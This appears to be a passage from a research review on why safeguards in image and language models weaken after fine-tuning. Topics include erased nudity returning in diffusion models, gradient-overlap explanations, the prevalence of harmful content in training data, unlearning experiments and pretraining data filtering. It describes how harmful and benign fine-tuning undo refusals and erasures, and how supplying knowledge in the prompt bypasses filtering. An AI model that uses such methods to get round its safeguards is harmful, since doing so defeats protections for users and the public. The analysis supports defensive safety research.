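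These figures are the best evidence that nudity returns more easily than some other subjects, but they are imprecise. The scores for the gun and the style are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests that each is based on about fifty pictures. If the nudity score is also based on about fifty, the 16-point gap between nudity and the gun is only about twice its standard error. The gap on searched prompts is wider and harder to attribute to chance.

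The three subjects again had different detectors, and the one for nudity was easy to trigger. Li, Xiong and colleagues counted a picture as a failure if the detector found any of nine exposed body parts, including feet, armpits and bellies. Those three made up 342 of the 646 exposed parts that Gong and colleagues counted for the original Stable Diffusion v1.4. A picture of someone in sandals or a sleeveless dress could therefore count as a return of nudity. If fine-tuning only made the model better at drawing whole figures again, the score could rise without any picture becoming sexual.

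The prompts also differed in whether they named the erased subject. In the paper's examples, every prompt in the style test names Van Gogh and every prompt in the gun test names a kind of gun, but most of the nudity prompts describe paintings or portraits of women without mentioning nakedness. A method that redirects a word has less effect on a prompt that doesn't contain it. This may explain why UCE, though stable for celebrities, began at 0.28 for nudity and rose to 0.54.

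Detector errors are probably a smaller problem. Alam and colleagues compared their automatic checks with the majority verdict of three people on 250 pictures. The checks missed 10% of the unsafe pictures in the nudity category, 17% in violence and 8% in weapons. Errors of this size could reorder two categories with similar scores but not produce the gap between 77% and 20%.

### The same erasure after different training pictures

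Kim and colleagues also tested several subjects, and they included something that the other two studies lack: the scores of an unerased model after the same fine-tuning. This makes it possible to calculate how much of an erasure the training undid:

share undone = (score after fine-tuning − score before) / (score of the unerased model after the same fine-tuning − score before)

A share of 0% means the erasure held, and 100% means the model behaved as if nothing had been erased. The calculation accounts for different starting levels and ceilings, but it doesn't make different detectors equivalent.

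The researchers used three collections of cartoon-style pictures. One showed Pokémon and contained no humans, another showed characters from the manga series *Naruto*, and the last consisted of anime drawings that were sometimes suggestive but never explicit. After erasure with ESD and training on the suggestive drawings, the share of pictures with exposed body parts rose from 11.5% to 40.0%. An unerased model trained on the same drawings reached 52.5%. The share undone was therefore 28.5 / 41.0, or 70%. The same calculation gives these results for the other cases:

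| Erased subject | Pokémon | *Naruto* characters | Suggestive drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 18% | 31% | 70% |
| Harmful content | 51% | 45% | 70% |
| Van Gogh's style | 29% | 24% | 59% |

After training on Pokémon pictures, the erasure of nudity was the best preserved of the three, and the erasure of a broad category of harmful content was the worst preserved. Nudity returned as much as harmful content only after training on suggestive drawings. The table covers training that changed all the weights. When the researchers instead stored both the erasure and the later training in small sets of added weights, harmful content returned most after training on each of the three image collections.

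The results of Li, Xiong and colleagues and those of Kim and colleagues are mostly compatible. Nudity returned more than a gun or a painter's style after training on dog pictures, but not more than harmful content in general after training on cartoons. The results disagree on whether nudity or Van Gogh's style returns more, which depended on the pictures and the method. The common claim that safeguards against sexual content fail first therefore has better support for image models than for chat models, but it holds only in comparison with some other subjects and under some kinds of training.

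Whether an erased subject returns depends more on the erasure method than on the subject. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, found that training on harmless data could make a model nearly as harmful as it was before erasure, even with the best existing methods. They then designed ResAlign to withstand such training. In the later tests by Li, Xiong and colleagues, nudity on ordinary prompts never rose by more than two percentage points after erasure with ResAlign.

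### Why unrelated pictures can undo an erasure

Li, Gu and colleagues suspect that most methods make a model safe only at the exact weights where erasure ends. Fine-tuning moves the weights a short distance, and nearby weights may produce the erased subject. Their method, ResAlign, therefore simulates later fine-tuning during erasure and penalizes any harmfulness that it restores. ResAlign's success fits this explanation but doesn't show why training on harmless pictures should move the weights in a harmful direction.

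Suriyakumar and colleagues propose an answer based on gradients. Training moves a model's weights opposite to the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Suppose that restoring the erased subject requires moving the weights in a particular direction. If the update from the new pictures points partly in that direction, training on them will partly restore the subject. The researchers call this alignment "overlap". How far the weights move also depends on curvature, meaning how quickly the slope of the loss changes as they move. Where curvature is low, even a small gradient can move the weights a long way.

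An example with two weights shows how the two factors combine. Let a be the movement in the erased direction and b the movement in an unrelated direction that the new pictures mainly call for. Suppose that training pushes with a total strength of 1, of which 0.1 acts in the erased direction. By Pythagoras, the rest is √(1 − 0.1²) = 0.995. With a curvature of 0.01 in the erased direction and 1 in the other, the loss changes by

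−0.1a − 0.995b + ½ × 0.01a² + ½ × 1b²

Movement in each direction stops when the push equals the resistance. In the erased direction, 0.1 = 0.01a, so a = 10. In the other direction, 0.995 = b, so b is about 1. The movement in the erased direction is therefore about ten times as large, although the push is about a tenth as strong.

The weights move more slowly along the erased direction at first. If each training step moves the weights by a tenth of the current gradient, then after 10 steps they have moved 0.10 along the erased direction and 0.65 along the other. After 100 steps the distances are nearly equal, at 0.95 and 1.00. Movement along the erased direction then pulls ahead, reaching 6.3 after 1,000 steps. An erased subject that returned by this route would therefore come back late, after the model had learned what it could from the new pictures.

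Kim and colleagues observed the opposite order. In models fine-tuned on Pokémon pictures, the share of unsafe images rose steeply near the beginning, while the cartoon style appeared more slowly. They suggest that the weights first move back towards their original state before taking in the new material. A separate experiment supports this. When they subtracted the fine-tuning change from the model, nudity became rarer, even when they prompted for it, so the change must have contained something like the reverse of the erasure. Strong overlap with that reversal from the start would explain both observations better than a slow drift along a direction of low curvature.

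The formal version of the account concerns a much simpler model, which predicts the noise by multiplying the noisy picture by a single matrix W. The picture is a mixture of an original and noise in which α is the original's share. After a perfect erasure, W is zero in the erased directions. Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that the gradient's component in those directions is at least

2 × √(1 − α) × √γ

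where γ measures how far the directions that fine-tuning uses overlap with the erased ones, taking the worst case. They also derive a lower limit for the resulting movement of the weights by dividing this by the curvature, αv + (1 − α). Here v is the largest variance of the new pictures within the erased directions. If the new pictures hardly vary there, v is small, the curvature is low and the movement can be large.

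The proof supports the role of overlap less than it seems to. In this simple model, the exact gradient has size 2 × √(1 − α) in every erased direction, whatever the pictures show. Overlap doesn't affect this size because random noise reaches every direction, so learning to remove noise from any picture restores W everywhere. The second limit also assumes that training reaches the lowest point of the loss along the gradient, and ordinary fine-tuning may stop well short of that. The researchers leave open whether the results extend to nonlinear networks, which include all practical image models. Overlap remains a plausible explanation for those models, but it needs experimental support.

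*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a defence that builds on this idea. The method first records the directions a model uses for subjects it should keep, then lets erasure change the weights only at right angles to those directions. Later training on similar subjects should therefore not undo the erasure.

Li, Xiong and colleagues looked for the cause in the attention heads, small units that work in parallel within a cross-attention layer and each link words to regions of the picture. They fine-tuned an unerased model on dogs, cats, backpacks, toy cars and flowers, and ranked the heads by how little their output changed in direction and strength. When they later fine-tuned erased models, the thirty most stable heads ended up closer to their original behaviour than the others did. The researchers concluded that an erasure stored in stable heads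 is likely to be reversed, and designed a method that leaves those heads unchanged.

The method works, but leaving some heads unchanged during erasure may matter more than which heads are left. For a model with guns erased, sparing the thirty most stable heads reduced the gun's return after fine-tuning from 34% of prompts to 6%. Sparing either thirty random heads or the thirty least stable ones reduced it to 4%. Sparing the stable heads worked better on searched prompts, where the gun appeared in 16% of cases, against 42% for random heads and 38% for the least stable. Most of that advantage existed before fine-tuning, when the rates were 10%, 34% and 28%. The researchers ran this comparison only for the gun, so it cannot show whether nudity returns more because its erasure depends more on stable heads.

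### Do pictures of people bring nudity back?

If overlap matters, the subjects that return most should be those most like the pictures people usually train on. Nude and clothed figures have the same faces, limbs, skin and poses, so training a model on ordinary pictures of people might push its weights towards nudity more than towards guns or Iron Man. Since people often fine-tune image models to draw a particular person, this could explain why nudity has a reputation for returning first. This is an inference, because none of these studies measured the overlap between the gradients from ordinary portraits and the direction of an erased subject such as nudity.

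The closest test of the overlap account comes from Kim and colleagues, who compared training collections and concluded that safeguards weaken more when the new pictures resemble the erased subject. Training on suggestive drawings undid 52 percentage points more of the nudity erasure than training on Pokémon pictures, which show no humans. Resemblance cannot explain all of this difference, because the drawings also brought back more of Van Gogh's style (by 30 points) and more harmful content (by 20), so they apparently disturbed the model more in general. Still, the difference was largest for nudity, as the overlap account predicts, and it was again when the researchers stored the changes in added weights (26 points, against 9 for the style and 10 for harmful content).

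The effect may come from the suggestiveness of the drawings rather than the people in them. The *Naruto* pictures help separate the two because they show human characters but were not chosen for suggestiveness. With all weights trained, they undid 13 points more of the nudity erasure than the Pokémon pictures did, and slightly less of the other two erasures. With added weights, the pattern disappeared, as nudity gained 2 points, harmful content 16 and the style 19. On this evidence, suggestive pictures restore nudity in particular, but it is unclear whether ordinary pictures of people do too.

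Erased nudity can return without training on pictures of people. Training on four photographs of a dog raised the nudity score of the UCE model from 0.28 to 0.54. Li, Xiong and colleagues also compared training on a person with training on a vase, but only in models from which they had erased guns. With ResAlign, guns appeared for 10% of prompts after training on the person and 12% after training on the vase. With their own method, the figure was 4% in both cases. The overlap account predicts little difference between the two, because neither a person nor a vase looks much like a gun. Repeating the experiment with nudity erased would test the inference directly.

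## How common each kind of material is in training data

Qi and colleagues suggested that a safeguard may weaken sooner if the pretraining data contained more of the material it guards against. If so, when two harm categories received the same safety training and a model refuses both equally often, the model should need less further training before it again produces material from the category that was more common in its pretraining data.

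Prevalence, the share of a model's pretraining data that belongs to a category, can explain the observed differences only if it varies between categories and if higher prevalence makes refusals easier to undo. Researchers have measured prevalence several times, with conflicting results. The evidence on whether it affects how easily refusals are undone is indirect, and comes from a theory about how datasets compete inside a model and from attempts to make models forget facts.

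### Web text

Most large text datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, examined about 5.8 million pages from its late 2020 release. To find sexual content, they searched for words and phrases typical of adult websites. At least one appeared on 2.36% of the pages, three or more on 1.36%, and ten or more on 0.73%. To find hate speech, they used a word list and two trained classifiers. Three or more matches with the word list appeared on 6.38% of pages, and the classifiers flagged 4.02% and 5.24%.

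By this count, hate speech is more common on the web than sexual content. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, came to the opposite result. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label a million pages from Common Crawl and a million from each of two filtered datasets derived from it, C4 and FineWeb. Their instructions separated pages that are harmful in themselves from pages that only report on or discuss a harmful subject. These are the shares of harmful pages:

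| Kind of harm | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Misinformation and bias | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The two studies roughly agree on sexual content but differ by a factor of twenty to thirty on hate. On 491 expert-labelled pages, GPT-4o found 87% of the sexual ones and 61% of the hateful or violent ones, a difference far too small to explain the gap. Most of the gap probably comes from what each method counts. A word list flags a news report that quotes a slur, while Mendu and colleagues class such a report as discussion. Many pages that one of the earlier classifiers flagged as hate speech were also pornography describing violence against particular ethnic groups, so a different method might have counted them as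 sexual.

Raw web shares also overstate how much sexual material language models see, because developers filter the web before training. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports and found eight approaches to filtering. Falcon's developers blocked whole websites on a blacklist, and C4's developers removed text containing words from a list of obscene terms. Both methods suit pornography, which is mostly on dedicated sites and has a distinctive vocabulary, but a list of obscene terms would miss a guide to smuggling that contains none of them.

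The table fits this explanation. Sexual pages are less than a quarter as common in C4 as in Common Crawl, while the share of pages on illegal activities hardly differs. The sexual pages that remain are also milder. Explicit pornography made up 78% of the harmful sexual material in Common Crawl, but about half of such material in the filtered datasets was subtler, such as racy descriptions of people.

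Quality filters can also reduce sexual content, even when they weren't designed to. Luccioni and Viviano scored each page by how well a language model trained on high-quality text could predict it. In the best-scoring third, 0.08% of pages had ten or more sexual terms, about a ninth of the share in the whole sample. One hate-speech classifier flagged 5.77% of the pages in that third, a slightly higher share than in the whole sample.

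The hypothesis therefore predicts that sexual content should return first for some datasets but not for others. In Common Crawl, sexual pages are almost three times as common as pages on illegal activities. In FineWeb the two are equally common, and in C4 sexual pages are rarer. Researchers have compared safeguards by category mostly in chat models from companies that do not publish their training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier list ten models or model families, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports do not mention filtering harmful material.

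Fraud is harder to explain with the hypothesis, since it has the best evidence of early weakening in chat models. Mendu and colleagues count guides to financial fraud among illegal activities, but hacking and smuggling made up about 80% of that group. If the topics do not overlap, fraud makes up at most about a fifth of the group, or less than 0.2% of FineWeb, which is well below the share of sexual pages.

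A fair test of the hypothesis would have to fix in advance which documents count towards each category. A defender of the hypothesis could argue that harmful pages are the wrong thing to count, because a model can learn what a bank's letters look like, and so how to fake one, from the ordinary business correspondence that fills the web. The same reasoning might explain why safeguards against political campaigning weaken early. But if any useful text counts towards a category, its prevalence becomes almost impossible to measure, and nearly any ranking could fit the hypothesis.

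### Images and captions

The developers of Stable Diffusion trained it on parts of LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned pictures from the web. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reports that a detector flagged 3% of the pictures as pornographic or sexualised. The researchers tagged these pictures instead of removing them, so that users of the dataset could decide whether to use them. The detector covers more than nudity, because its training examples included merely "sexy" pictures as well as pornographic photographs and drawings.

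When the share is this small, even a low error rate can distort it. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pictures, about a third of the 3% would be errors. An earlier version wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless pictures in a test. By the LAION team's own figures, the final version was 96.1% accurate on 3,000 hand-labelled pictures, but we can't tell from this how often it wrongly flags the ordinary pictures that make up most of the web.

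In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran a hate-speech classifier on 3.2 million captions from the earlier LAION-400M collection and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B. They counted a caption if the classifier gave a probability above one half that it was hateful, aimed at a particular group, or aggressive. The share was 0.298% for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-5B. Sampling error is negligible with so many captions, but the result depends on one classifier and one threshold.

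Sexual pictures are about ten times as common in LAION as hateful captions, although a share of pictures and a share of captions are not really comparable. The classifier labeled the caption hateful for 6.25% of the pictures that the LAION detector flagged as sexual, compared with 0.24% of the others. Removing sexual pictures therefore also removes some hateful text.

Newer collections start with less sexual material or remove more of it. *MONET* (2026), a dataset for training text-to-image models, was built by first dropping pictures that an earlier safety revision of LAION had flagged, then removing every picture that any of several detectors flagged. The second step removed 1.19 million pictures, about 1% of what was left after the first. The true share of sexual pictures was probably lower, since a single false alarm was enough to remove a picture. The remaining 118.6 million pictures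 should contain very little sexual material, however common it is on the web.

The hypothesis fits one result on subjects erased from image models. In the experiments by Li, Xiong and colleagues, nudity returned more easily than guns or Van Gogh's style, and it may well have been more common in the training images. But none of these studies counted the training images that showed guns or Van Gogh's style. The developers of Stable Diffusion also selected subsets of LAION for resolution and attractiveness, which could have raised or lowered the share of nudity.

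### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed argument for why prevalence should matter. It proposes that fine-tuned models show elasticity, meaning that they drift back towards their pretraining distribution (the probabilities they assigned to texts after pretraining).

Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Training raises the probability the model gives to the actual tokens, which shortens the compressed text. A model trained on several datasets is like a single compression scheme shared between them, and the scheme suits the larger datasets best because they contribute most of the text.

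The theorem concerns a large dataset D₁, which stands for pretraining, and a small one, D₂, which stands for safety training. A third dataset D₃, smaller still, stands for later fine-tuning. As D₃ grows, the model's fit to both of the others changes. The fit to D₂ changes faster than the fit to D₁, by a factor proportional to |D₁| / |D₂|, where the bars denote the size of a dataset. Ji and colleagues summarise the result as

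F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔD_KL(model, Dᵢ)

Here D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and ΔD_KL is the change in the model's distance from dataset Dᵢ. F is the same for both datasets, so the distance from a dataset a thousand times as large changes only a thousandth as much. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, with the larger dataset as the stiffer spring. The same force acts on both springs, and the stiffer one stretches less.

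Suppose two harm categories each receive 10,000 refusals in safety training, and the pretraining data contains 10 million documents on the first and 100,000 on the second. The ratio of pretraining documents to refusals is then 1,000 in the first category and 10 in the second. By the formula, later fine-tuning changes the model's fit to the refusals 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining documents in the first category, and 10 times as much in the second. These ratios alone don't show that refusals in the first category are a hundred times as fragile.

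The example applies the theorem to categories within a dataset, but the theorem concerns whole datasets. The example also assumes that the datasets are statistically independent, although documents about fraud share most of their language with the rest of the web. Finally, it exaggerates the likely differences in how common the categories are. In a corpus of a billion pages, 10 million documents would be 1%, close to the share of sexual pages in FineWeb, and 100,000 would be 0.01%. These shares differ by a factor of 100, while the most and least common kinds of harm that Mendu and colleagues measured in FineWeb differ by a factor of about five.

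More seriously, the ratio doesn't show how fast the refusals weaken. In the proof, when D₁ is much larger than D₂, the fit to D₂ changes at a rate roughly proportional to |D₂| / |D₁|, and the fit to D₁ changes at a rate roughly proportional to the square of that. Both fits therefore become more stable as the pretraining data grow, and the ratio rises only because the fit to the pretraining data stabilises faster. In the example, the fit to the refusals would change at least a hundred times more slowly in the category with more documents, which is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts.

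This follows from treating all the training as one mixture. If fine-tuning adds 1,000 documents, they make up about 0.01% of the mixture in the first category and 0.9% in the second, so they disturb the first mixture much less. Real training happens in stages, with safety training after pretraining and fine-tuning last, and the theorem doesn't account for this order.

The theorem also has a sign problem. Ji and colleagues measure fit as a constant minus the compressed length, so a higher value should mean a better fit, but they interpret it as a worse fit. By their own definition, the theorem would mean that the model's fit to both datasets improves as the third dataset grows. The proof also assumes that probabilities follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with the same parameters for every dataset. They call this assumption the main limitation of their theory.

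The evidence for elasticity therefore comes mainly from the experiments. In one set, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved copies at three stages. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. On safety data some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327 for Llama-2-13B. The two directions also used different answers, so part of the gap may be due to the earlier copies' answers being easier to predict.

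The other experiments are more relevant to safeguards. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Safety fell quickly at first and then levelled off. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but lost that safety faster, and ended up less safe than the others. A parallel experiment with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern. When the researchers reversed the order and trained on negative reviews first, the models moved back towards positive ones just as readily, so the effect is not specific to harmful material.

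Ji and colleagues also repeated the test on copies of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. The copies with more pretraining lost their safe behaviour faster at first, as the hypothesis predicts but contrary to what the formulas in the proof imply. However, the later copies had been trained on more of every kind of material, and they may also have been better at learning from any new examples, including the unsafe ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that doubling the sexual material in the data, with all else equal, would weaken the safeguard on sexual content in particular.

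### Frequent and rare facts

Experiments on unlearning can vary how often a single piece of knowledge appears in the training data. The most direct test is by Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*. They invented 10,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and other attributes, and trained small GPT-2 models on their biographies. One group of biographies appeared ten times as often as the rest, in varied wording. The models were also trained to answer questions about half of the people, and by the end of training they could answer most questions about the other half.

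The researchers then tried to remove single attributes, such as a person's employer, with three kinds of unlearning. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the correct answer less probable. SimNPO also penalises the correct answer, but uses a loss adapted from training on human preferences. Refusal training teaches the model to answer "I don't know". All three also trained the model to keep answering questions about other people correctly.

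Krishnan and colleagues tested the result by asking the questions again and by giving the model the start of a biography to see whether it would complete the missing attribute. In the smallest model, gradient ascent cut the accuracy of answers about employers to below 20% for both frequent and rare people, so questions alone would have shown no effect of frequency. But the model still completed biographies of frequent people better than those of rare people, by about 20 percentage points. This gap persisted in larger models and with SimNPO.

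Since the researchers chose at random which invented people would appear more often, frequency itself must have caused the difference. But the experiment differs from ordinary pretraining. The models had at most 210 million weights and trained on the data 100 times, so even the rare biographies appeared about a hundred times each.

A second experiment used OLMo-7B, a model whose pretraining data are public, and real facts about capitals, book authors and other subjects. The researchers counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared close together in the data. The rare facts were again easier to remove than the frequent ones, which appeared at least 100 times as often. When unlearning stopped the model from stating a frequent fact, the model still answered true-or-false questions about it almost perfectly. The effect of frequency is harder to isolate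 here, because a well-known capital is also connected to more of the other facts the model has learned.

Refusal training gave a different result, and most safeguards in chat models are refusals. In the biography experiment, the models learned to say "I don't know", but their ability to complete the biographies never fell below 98%, whether the people appeared often or rarely in the training data. Refusal training changed how the models answered questions but left the knowledge in place. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models memorised the new reply, which they had never seen in pretraining.

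Frequency therefore affected how much knowledge survived, but only when the training tried to destroy that knowledge. This limits what the experiment can show about refusals, because if a model still knows both a common and a rare subject almost perfectly, the amount of knowledge left cannot explain why refusals fail sooner for one than for the other.

Knowledge from pretraining is also harder to remove than knowledge from fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested two models that accept both images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The models knew real faces and landmarks from pretraining and had learned invented ones through fine-tuning. Under the same unlearning procedure, knowledge of the invented ones collapsed within the first pass through the data, while knowledge of the real ones faded much more slowly.

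They also give a mathematical reason for the difference. Knowledge from fine-tuning can always be removed without harming anything else, in principle, by going back to the weights from before the fine-tuning. Knowledge from pretraining has no such earlier state. Let γ be the required drop in the model's score on the subject to be removed. Under their assumptions, the loss in the score on other subjects is at least

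μγ² / (2K²) − ε₀γ / K

K limits how quickly the score on the removed subject can change as the weights move, so the weights must move at least γ / K. The constant μ measures how sharply performance on other subjects falls with distance, and ε₀ allows for a small initial improvement. If ε₀ is close to zero, doubling the required drop quadruples the minimum loss, though the actual loss may be larger.

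Refusals come from fine-tuning, and most harmful knowledge comes from pretraining. If the result carries over from facts to behaviour, later training should erase refusals more easily than the knowledge behind them. That would help explain why safeguards are fragile in general, but not why they differ between categories, because refusals come from fine-tuning and knowledge from pretraining for fraud and sexual content alike.

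Rare material isn't always the easiest to remove either. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, studied the removal of sets of training pictures from image classifiers. They gave each picture a memorisation score:

memorisation = P(correct | picture included in training) − P(correct | picture left out)

Suppose a classifier labels an ordinary photograph of a cat correctly 99% of the time if the photograph was in its training data and 98% of the time if it was not. The score is the difference, 0.01, which is small because the model can learn the same thing from thousands of other cat photographs. An odd picture with a wrong label might score 0.9, since the model can only give that label if it has memorised the picture. High-scoring pictures tend to be unusual, and sets of them were harder to unlearn with most methods.

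This is consistent with the experiments on facts, because the two groups wanted to remove different things. Zhao and colleagues wanted a model that behaves as if it had never seen particular pictures. The original model already behaves that way for the cat photograph, so there is almost nothing to remove. Krishnan and colleagues wanted to remove a fact itself, along with everything the model had learned from its many repetitions. A harm category is more like the fact, because a developer wants the model to stop producing the material no matter which documents taught it.

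Zhao and colleagues also found that all the unlearning methods did worse when the model represented the pictures to be removed much like those to be kept. Methods that train the model to give new labels did worst. The same may apply to harm categories. A fraudulent letter closely resembles an honest one, whereas sexual content has its own vocabulary. Resemblance to permitted material might therefore matter more than prevalence, though Zhao and colleagues did not test text or refusals.

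### From facts to refusals

There are two main objections to using this evidence to explain weakened safeguards. First, the evidence concerns single facts, such as a country's capital, which a model either gives or doesn't, while a harm category such as fraud covers many tasks, from forged invoices to fake charities, that each draw on different knowledge. Second, a frequent fact that survives unlearning never left the model, so its survival doesn't show how fast a fact would come back after being removed.

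Qi, Wei and colleagues found that unlearned information is often easy to recover. Chew and colleagues found a related weakness that appears without any retraining. After unlearning with a method called RMU, LLaVA's accuracy on the removed subjects fell from 75% to 5% when a picture showed the subject, but only from 80% to 74% when the question named it in words. The method had mostly stopped the model from using the picture to retrieve what it knew. These results do not compare subjects that are common in training data with rare ones. To do that, researchers would need to suppress both to the same level, retrain the model on unrelated data and measure which returned sooner.

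Prevalence in pretraining data could also affect refusals by making a model more inclined to produce one kind of material than another, even if it knows both subjects equally well. Safety training would then have to overcome a stronger tendency for the first kind. Suppose that before safety training a model is ten times as likely to comply as to refuse in category A, and equally likely to do either in category B. If the developer trains it until it complies with 1% of requests in both, or odds of 1 to 99, safety training has divided the odds of complying by 990 in category A and by 99 in category B.

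How much compliance returns depends on how fine-tuning weakens refusal. If it reverses half of safety training's effect on the log-odds of complying, the odds rise by a factor of √990, about 31, in category A and √99, about 10, in category B. The model then complies with about 24% of requests in A and 9% in B, so compliance returns further in the category where the original tendency to comply was stronger. If fine-tuning instead multiplies the odds by the same factor in every category, such as ten, the model complies with about 9% of requests in both, regardless of its original tendencies.

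Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning adds a push to comply more than it reverses safety training. In the fine-tuned models that Guo and colleagues examined, a refusal signal was still present, but a stronger tendency to comply overrode it. However, their method can't rule out a mixture of both effects, and even a partial reversal would mean that how common each kind of material is in training data has some influence on how easily its safeguards are removed.

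The argument also assumes that a pretrained model is more inclined to produce the kinds of material that were common in its data. Mendu and colleagues provide some relevant evidence from six pretrained models without safety training. They gave the models the openings of 10,376 texts and had GPT-4o judge each opening together with its continuation. When the opening was harmful, the text stayed harmful most often for sexual content (80%), followed by illegal activities (74%), self-inflicted harm (72%), hate and violence (65%) and misinformation and bias (61%). Because GPT-4o judged the openings too, these figures partly reflect how harmful the openings were.

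The order changed when the opening was harmless or only discussed a harmful subject. The continuation then became harmful most often for self-inflicted harm (15%) and least often for hate and violence (7%), with sexual content at 11%. Self-inflicted harm is also the most common kind of harm in FineWeb, and hate is the least common. In Common Crawl, sexual content is the most common by a wide margin. The models' behaviour therefore resembles the filtered data in FineWeb more than the raw web data in Common Crawl, as one would expect if prevalence shapes what a model tends to produce. But with only five categories, the match could easily be a coincidence, and the researchers did not have the models' training data to compare.

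## What happens when a category is filtered out before training

Counts of web pages can only show whether safeguards are easier to remove for the kinds of material that are common in training data. Data filtering is closer to an experiment, because researchers can train two models on the same data but remove one kind of material for one of them. If prevalence makes safeguards easier to remove, the model that never saw the material should need more fine-tuning before it produces any.

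Filtering experiments don't isolate the effect of prevalence, because removing nearly all of a category's material also leaves the model unable to produce it, which is a different safeguard from a refusal. Some of these experiments used models without any safety training, so they show how fast an ability comes back, not how fast a refusal weakens.

### A missing field of biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They left one model's data unfiltered and, for the others, removed documents that touched on the biology behind biological weapons. The filter started from a list of terms typical of such documents. Its strictest version discarded every document that contained at least two of them, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version, used only for the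 last 50 billion tokens, passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which let almost half of them through. The strict filter must therefore have removed a lot of harmless biology too.

The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions, leaving out those that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model answered 43.6% correctly, and the model with the gentler filter answered 33.9%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing. In a harder format that did not show the options together, the filtered models did no better than chance. Scores on a broad test of general knowledge hardly changed, at 45.7% and 44.7%.

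The researchers then did harmful fine-tuning, training the filtered models on scientific papers about the missing subject. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of a subject. Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering at first, but a small amount of fine-tuning undid it.

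The benign fine-tuning result is more relevant to why categories differ. Training on encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This is the best evidence so far that a model that lacks a capability still lacks it after harmless training.

EleutherAI led the research, and its *Deep Ignorance* summary for general readers describes the effect of filtering as resistance, not robustness. Filtering should hinder people who have little relevant data, but enough good data would overcome it.

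The protection also depends on nobody supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Without the summaries, the filtered models scored close to chance. With the relevant summary in the prompt, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model, because they could still reason with facts they hadn't learned in training. Adding circuit breaking to the filter stopped the models from using the summaries this way, but no tested combination of defences withstood harmful fine-tuning together with a summary in the prompt.

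### Medicine without the medical words

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing whole documents discards useful text, since a page about farming may contain one sentence about an infection, so they trained a classifier to mark individual medical tokens and hid those tokens from the model during pretraining. For the same loss of medical ability, hiding tokens reduced the model's knowledge of biology less than removing documents did.

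To express the size of the effect, they calculated how little computation an unfiltered model would need to become equally bad at predicting medical text:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

For the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold. Removing whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both figures describe how inefficiently the filtered model learned medicine during pretraining, not how much fine-tuning it would need to learn medicine later. They also make the underlying gap look larger than it is, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to compute to the power −0.05, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss only 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss 19% higher.

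Rathi and Radford measured relearning separately, by fine-tuning the models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. At the largest size, the model trained with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as a model treated with the unlearning method RMU. The model trained with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many, a much smaller advantage for filtering than in the biology experiment.

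Filtering looked even weaker in a later experiment of the same kind. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical fifth of the training text for models with up to about a billion weights. The largest model then needed training on only 0.10 million tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to match the unfiltered model. The filtered biology models had withstood about 3,000 times as much text. Hiding individual medical tokens raised the amount needed to 0.23 million tokens.

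Differences in model size and filtering may explain some of that gap, but the choice of test probably explains more. Medical papers are predictable largely because of their format and vocabulary, which a model learns quickly. The unfiltered model had also seen few medical papers, since it was trained on educational web pages, so its performance was easy to match. Answering an exam question, by contrast, requires knowing a particular fact. A filter can therefore seem strong or weak depending on whether the test measures facts or fluency, and harm categories differ in how much they depend on each.

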